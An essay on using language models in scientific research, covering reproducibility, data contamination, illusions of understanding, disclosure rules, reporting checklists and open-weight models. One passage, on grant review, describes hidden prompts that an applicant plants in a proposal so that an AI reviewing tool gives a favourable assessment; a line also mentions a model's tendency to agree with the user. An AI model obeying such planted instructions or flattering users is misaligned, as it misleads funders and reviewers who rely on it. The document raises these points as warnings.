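Scientists expect others to be able to repeat their work, and language models make this difficult in several ways. The simplest is random sampling. Users can often reduce the randomness by setting the model's temperature to zero. Boyko, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *An Interdisciplinary Outlook on Large Language Models for Scientific Research*, note that even then a change in punctuation or spacing may alter the output.

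Baumann and colleagues used a temperature of zero throughout, and their conclusions still changed with the model and the wording of the prompt. A repeatable result can also be wrong. In the example of the patient posts, a model with no randomness would produce the same false difference every time.

Providers also update their models. Bassan and colleagues point out that users cannot always see these updates, which may change the results of an identical prompt. Bisbee and colleagues found that the same prompt produced significantly different survey answers over three months. If the answer in the researcher's literature review changes from yes in March to no in June, the cause might be a new trial, a new version of the model or chance. Once the provider retires the March version, nobody can rerun it to find out the cause.

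This problem mostly does not affect mathematics. Outsiders cannot repeat the search behind OpenAI's October papers because the company has not released the model, but anyone with a powerful enough computer can rerun a Lean proof, even if the model no longer exists.

Another difficulty affects the tests that researchers use to decide whether a model is good enough. If the test material was in the training data, the model may remember the answers. Suppose a researcher checks how well a model extracts results from 100 published trials. It has seen summaries of 40 of them and gets all of those right, but gets only 70% of the other 60 right. Its score is

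(40 + 0.70 × 60) ÷ 100 = 82%

and on new trials the researcher should expect 70%. Pizard and colleagues avoided this by comparing the model's work with a synthesis that nobody had published. Baumann and colleagues could not do the same, since they needed datasets with public labels. Some of their models may have seen those labels, in which case the risk with new texts could be higher than they measured.

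### Believing one understands

Checks on outputs do not show whether the people using them understand the subject. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warn that researchers who rely on AI may believe they understand more about the world than they do, and that scientists may produce more while understanding less.

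They describe several forms of the illusion. Researchers may mistake a model's grasp of a subject, or its good predictions, for their own ability to explain the subject. They may think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools can test. They may also think a tool has no point of view, when it reflects the views of the people who built it and wrote its training data.

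Each of these could happen with the drug question. After reading a clear summary of 40 trials, the researcher might feel able to explain why the drug causes the disease until a colleague asks them to. If the model works best with published trials in English, the researcher may stop thinking about patient interviews or unpublished data. If many researchers use the same few models, they may all overlook the same things.

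Messeri and Crockett base their case mainly on existing research about how people think and how science works, not on experiments with scientists who use language models. Their case therefore shows that the danger of overestimating one's understanding is plausible, but not how common it is. People also overestimate how well they understand what they learn from textbooks and colleagues. But language models can explain almost anything on demand, with few of the hesitations that would show where a human expert's knowledge ran out.

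Even a proof that Lean has accepted can leave mathematicians without an explanation of why the theorem is true, which they want partly because the reasons suggest what to try next. Constantin's *OpenAI maths release* (2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI described the October papers as "the beginning, not the completion". In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's ability to prove theorems but are deeply concerned about calls to formalise all of mathematics as fast as possible. They think the work could greatly expand discovery if done well, but would probably do lasting damage if done badly. Formalisation is already moving quickly, and Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* describes a collection of formalised papers in 42 repositories that still needs human review.

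## Rules for responsible use in research

Journals, funders and research organisations have written rules for scientists who use language models. A researcher can follow most of them without finding out why a model gave its answer, as the drug question shows.

| What a rule may demand | What the researcher does | Possible without knowing why the model said yes? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | States that a model helped with the work | Yes |
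| Human checking | Reads the cited trials | Yes, though omissions are hard to spot |
| A responsible author | Answers for the paper's conclusion | Yes |
| Documentation | Records the model version, prompt, settings and date | Yes |
| Credit to sources | Cites the people whose work the answer draws on | Only in part |
| An explanation | Shows what the yes depended on | No |

### Authors who answer for the text

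In 2024 Porsdam Mann and colleagues published a framework for academic writing in the journal Nature Machine Intelligence. The University of Oxford's *New ethical framework to help navigate use of AI in academic research* lists its three criteria:

- People vet the work and guarantee its accuracy and integrity.
- People make a substantial contribution to it.
- Authors acknowledge openly how they used a language model.

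The framework includes a template, the LLM Use Acknowledgement, for authors to submit with a manuscript. Under the framework, language models should "neither lower nor raise the standard of responsibility" that already applies to research, according to Times Higher Education's *Scholars share guidelines for 'ethical' use of AI in research* (2024).

An author can meet all three criteria without explaining how the model reached its answer, because reading the trials shows whether the drug raises the risk. But keeping the old standard may take more work than before. A research assistant can usually say reliably which table a figure came from, but a model may invent the table.

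Medical journals have similar rules. In January 2026, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) added a section on AI to its recommendations. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* advises journals not to list chatbots as authors, because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality. Authors should describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper, and hiding it may count as misconduct. They also must not cite AI-generated material as a primary source, so the researcher would have to cite the trials rather than the model's answer.

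*Beyond principlism* (Lin, 2025) reports a consensus against AI authorship. Lin argues that papers listing a dead person as an author are not a counterexample, because that person could have taken responsibility while alive and a model never could.

Giving proper credit is hard when AI produced the text. ICMJE expects authors to be able to assert that their paper contains no plagiarism, including in AI-produced text. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) warn that a model's output may rest on someone else's results and need a citation. A researcher can search for copied wording but has no reliable way to trace a reworded idea to its source. Finding the missing credits in OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof took a committee of experts. Most authors have no such committee, so they can break this rule without ever knowing it.

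### Lin's five goals

Lin, a psychologist, thinks AI ethics has a "Triple-Too" problem: too many documents, principles that are too abstract, and too much attention to restrictions and risks. An inventory Lin cites lists more than 100 ethical frameworks, initiatives and policies from 2015 to 2022. Scientists often can't tell from these principles what to do. Fairness can mean equal outcomes for different groups or similar outcomes for similar people. Transparency can conflict with privacy if openness about a study would reveal details about its patients.

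Lin proposes five more specific goals and gives an example of misuse for each.

| Goal | Example of misuse |
|---|---|
| Understand a model's training and output | A researcher assesses patients with an AI tool and never compares the results with standard diagnostic methods |
| Respect privacy, confidentiality and copyright | An assistant gives a model confidential patient interviews without checking that this complies with privacy law |
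| Avoid plagiarism and policy violations | A scientist puts AI summaries into a paper without proper citations |
| Use AI where it improves on the alternatives | A clinical trial relies on an algorithm that gives some groups of patients worse treatment recommendations |
| Use AI transparently and reproducibly | A team keeps no record of its tools and prompts |

Lin's most useful addition is the comparison with alternatives. A model that mislabels one post in ten may do better than the paid workers a team would otherwise hire. The team would have to measure both separately for each group it wants to compare. But Lin goes too far in writing that "scientists have no moral option to disregard AI tools". By Lin's own test, a scientist who finds that a model does a task no better than existing methods has a good reason not to use it.

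Lin describes opacity almost in Bowman's words, as not knowing what types of knowledge, reasoning or goals are behind an output, and adds that closed models make the problem worse. When the stakes are high, Lin advises researchers to prefer tools with explainability features and to verify outputs against independent standards or by experiment. Verification is the safer of the two, because a chatbot's explanation may be only text the model generates about itself, which can be convincing and wrong.

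### What the rules ask for instead of an explanation

The European Commission's guidelines, now in their third version, date from May 2026 and are not binding. In them, the Commission calls generative models "black boxes" and says this makes cross-validation important, especially in automated data analysis. It does not ask researchers to explain a model's output. The guidelines draw partly on an earlier set of European ethical principles for developing AI systems, one of which was "explicability". The Commission's four principles for research are reliability, honesty, respect and accountability.

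Leaving out explicability is sensible for now. If a journal demanded an explanation of every output, most authors could only ask the model for one and paste it into the paper. Cross-validation is more useful, provided the comparison is independent. The trials are an independent check on the drug answer, but a second model trained on much of the same text may not be.

The Commission tells researchers to avoid substantial use of generative AI in peer review and the evaluation of grant proposals. It wants to protect applicants from biased or mistaken assessments and to keep unpublished work out of AI systems. It also warns funders about hidden prompts, instructions that a person reading a proposal cannot see but an AI tool may follow. An applicant could use one to ask for a favourable assessment. If a funder doesn't know why a model praised a proposal, it can't rule out that a hidden prompt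 was the reason.

### Reporting standards

Some rules require detailed records. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) gives medical researchers a checklist of 19 main items and 50 subitems. Of these, 14 main items and 32 subitems apply to every kind of study. A team that tests an existing model should report its name, version and last training date, the prompts, and settings such as temperature. If the model is closed, the team should also report the date it ran the model.

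No item on the checklist covers why the model gave a particular output. Some items cover the model's development, including the dates of the oldest and newest text used. Authors who did not build the model may state that this information is not available. This is fair, since they cannot report what a company keeps secret, but it means a study can satisfy the checklist while its readers learn almost nothing about what the model was trained on.

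*Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026), published in February, has 44 items and discusses six other recent guidelines for language models, so Lin's complaint about the number of documents also applies to reporting standards. A short rule can cover the essentials. For example, the Philippine Journal of Otolaryngology Head and Neck Surgery, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence*, asks authors who use AI for analysis to report the full prompt, the time and date of the query, and the tool and its version.

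### How often researchers comply

In *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, Yarar, Addis and colleagues (2026) examined 42 systematic reviews and rated them all as low or critically low in quality. They reported that about a quarter of research papers did not disclose their prompts, but that figure comes from a single review of 51 neurosurgery studies, so it is not an estimate for health research as a whole.

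Reviews in other fields found similar gaps. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* covered eight studies. None reported its prompts in full, three reported nothing about them, and only one referred to a reporting guideline for language models. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the TRIPOD-LLM checklist to 23 studies and found that they often left out details of their prompts and seldom shared code. Some of these studies may have been too early to follow the checklist, which came out in January 2025.

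Writing more requirements may not help much. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* concluded that existing guidelines already cover almost everything missing from the trials it examined, although none of those guidelines is specific to randomised trials. It recommends adding these requirements to the standard that trial authors already use. Lin also calls for enforcement, possibly including periodic audits of how researchers use AI.

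Few authors disclose using AI to prepare their papers. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026) summarises two studies of manuscripts submitted to JAMA Network and BMJ journals, in which 3.3% to 5.7% of authors disclosed using AI. More authors probably used it. Suppose authors used AI for 30 of 100 papers and disclosed it for five. Of the 95 papers without a statement, 25 would have involved AI, so a reader could conclude little from a missing statement.

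Authors have a reason not to disclose that they used AI. The Commission cites evidence that readers may give a text a lower score if they know AI helped write it, and it urges research organisations to make disclosure safe. It is also unclear which uses authors should disclose. The Commission asks them to disclose only substantial use, which includes interpreting data but not basic editing. *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), points out that editors may struggle to tell whether an author edited a model's draft or used a model to edit their own.

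### What a disclosure tells the reader

A researcher might disclose the use of a model by writing, "We used ChatGPT to find and summarise trials, and we checked its output." Even if this is true, readers would not know whether the model's "yes" was based on clinical trials, reports of a lawsuit or a tendency to agree with the user.

A statement that a language model was used still has some value, because readers then know to look for missing trials and invented figures. If the statement includes the model's version and the date, they can also identify affected papers when someone later discovers a fault in that version, much as a laboratory can trace experiments that used a contaminated batch of a chemical.

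The researcher could help readers more by publishing the search terms, the list of trials, and the figures taken from each trial, with page numbers. The paper's conclusion would then rest on evidence readers can check, and it would matter much less why the model originally answered yes.

### A workflow built around experts

Bassan and colleagues designed their toxicology workflow to rely on expert checks instead of explanations because, they say, nobody can directly trace a language model's reasoning. Research on hidden steps has made that claim too broad, but it holds for a toxicologist using ChatGPT. In their workflow, a model might, for example, extract the highest dose that caused no harm in an animal study. A toxicologist would then compare the number with the original report and decide whether that study should determine the safe limit for people.

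Bassan and colleagues present the workflow as a hypothesis. A team that adopts it could estimate how many errors its experts catch by planting some. Suppose a colleague secretly changes 20 extracted figures, and the expert finds 15 of them along with six genuine errors. The expert's detection rate is 15 ÷ 20 = 75%, so the estimated number of genuine errors is

6 ÷ 0.75 = 8

and about two probably remain. The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as genuine ones. With numbers this small it is rough, but it gives the team some evidence about its checking, which a statement that "experts reviewed the output" does not.

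### Should research require open-weight models?

Rules could also restrict which models researchers use. Lin cites Palmer, Smith and Spirling, who argued in 2023 that academics should explicitly justify using proprietary models. A stricter rule would allow only open-weight models.

There is a strong case for such a rule when a study's result depends on how a model behaves, as when the model labels texts or simulates survey answers. Other researchers could store the exact model and rerun the study years later. They could also test explanations of its output by changing its activations. Confidential data could stay on the institution's own computers, and the Commission already recommends that organisations run AI tools under their own control where possible and necessary.

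A strict rule would also have costs. At two bytes per parameter, a model the size of LLaMA 3.1 405B needs

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 gigabytes

of memory just to hold its parameters. Compression can reduce this, and smaller models need far less, but a poorly funded department may still find a commercial service cheaper. An institution that runs its own model also has to keep it secure. And the rule would have kept mathematicians from using the unreleased model behind OpenAI's October proofs, even though anyone can check the Lean versions without access to it.

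According to Hedfeld, releasing a model can weaken a company's incentive to invest and make misuse harder to control. Companies cannot be expected to keep accepting costs that their competitors avoid, so appeals to goodwill are unlikely to produce lasting openness. Hedfeld proposes "partially open" governance, with separate rules for a model's architecture, documentation, training data and parameters. Regulators could combine these rules with audits and different levels of access.

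Journals and funders could ask authors to use an open-weight model when the findings depend on the model's behaviour, or to explain why they needed a closed one. They could be more lenient when readers can check the result independently, as with a formal proof. If enough funders asked for this, companies would have a commercial reason to keep old versions available to researchers. But open weights alone would not show whose work an answer draws on. For researchers to search for those sources, developers would have to release the training data too.
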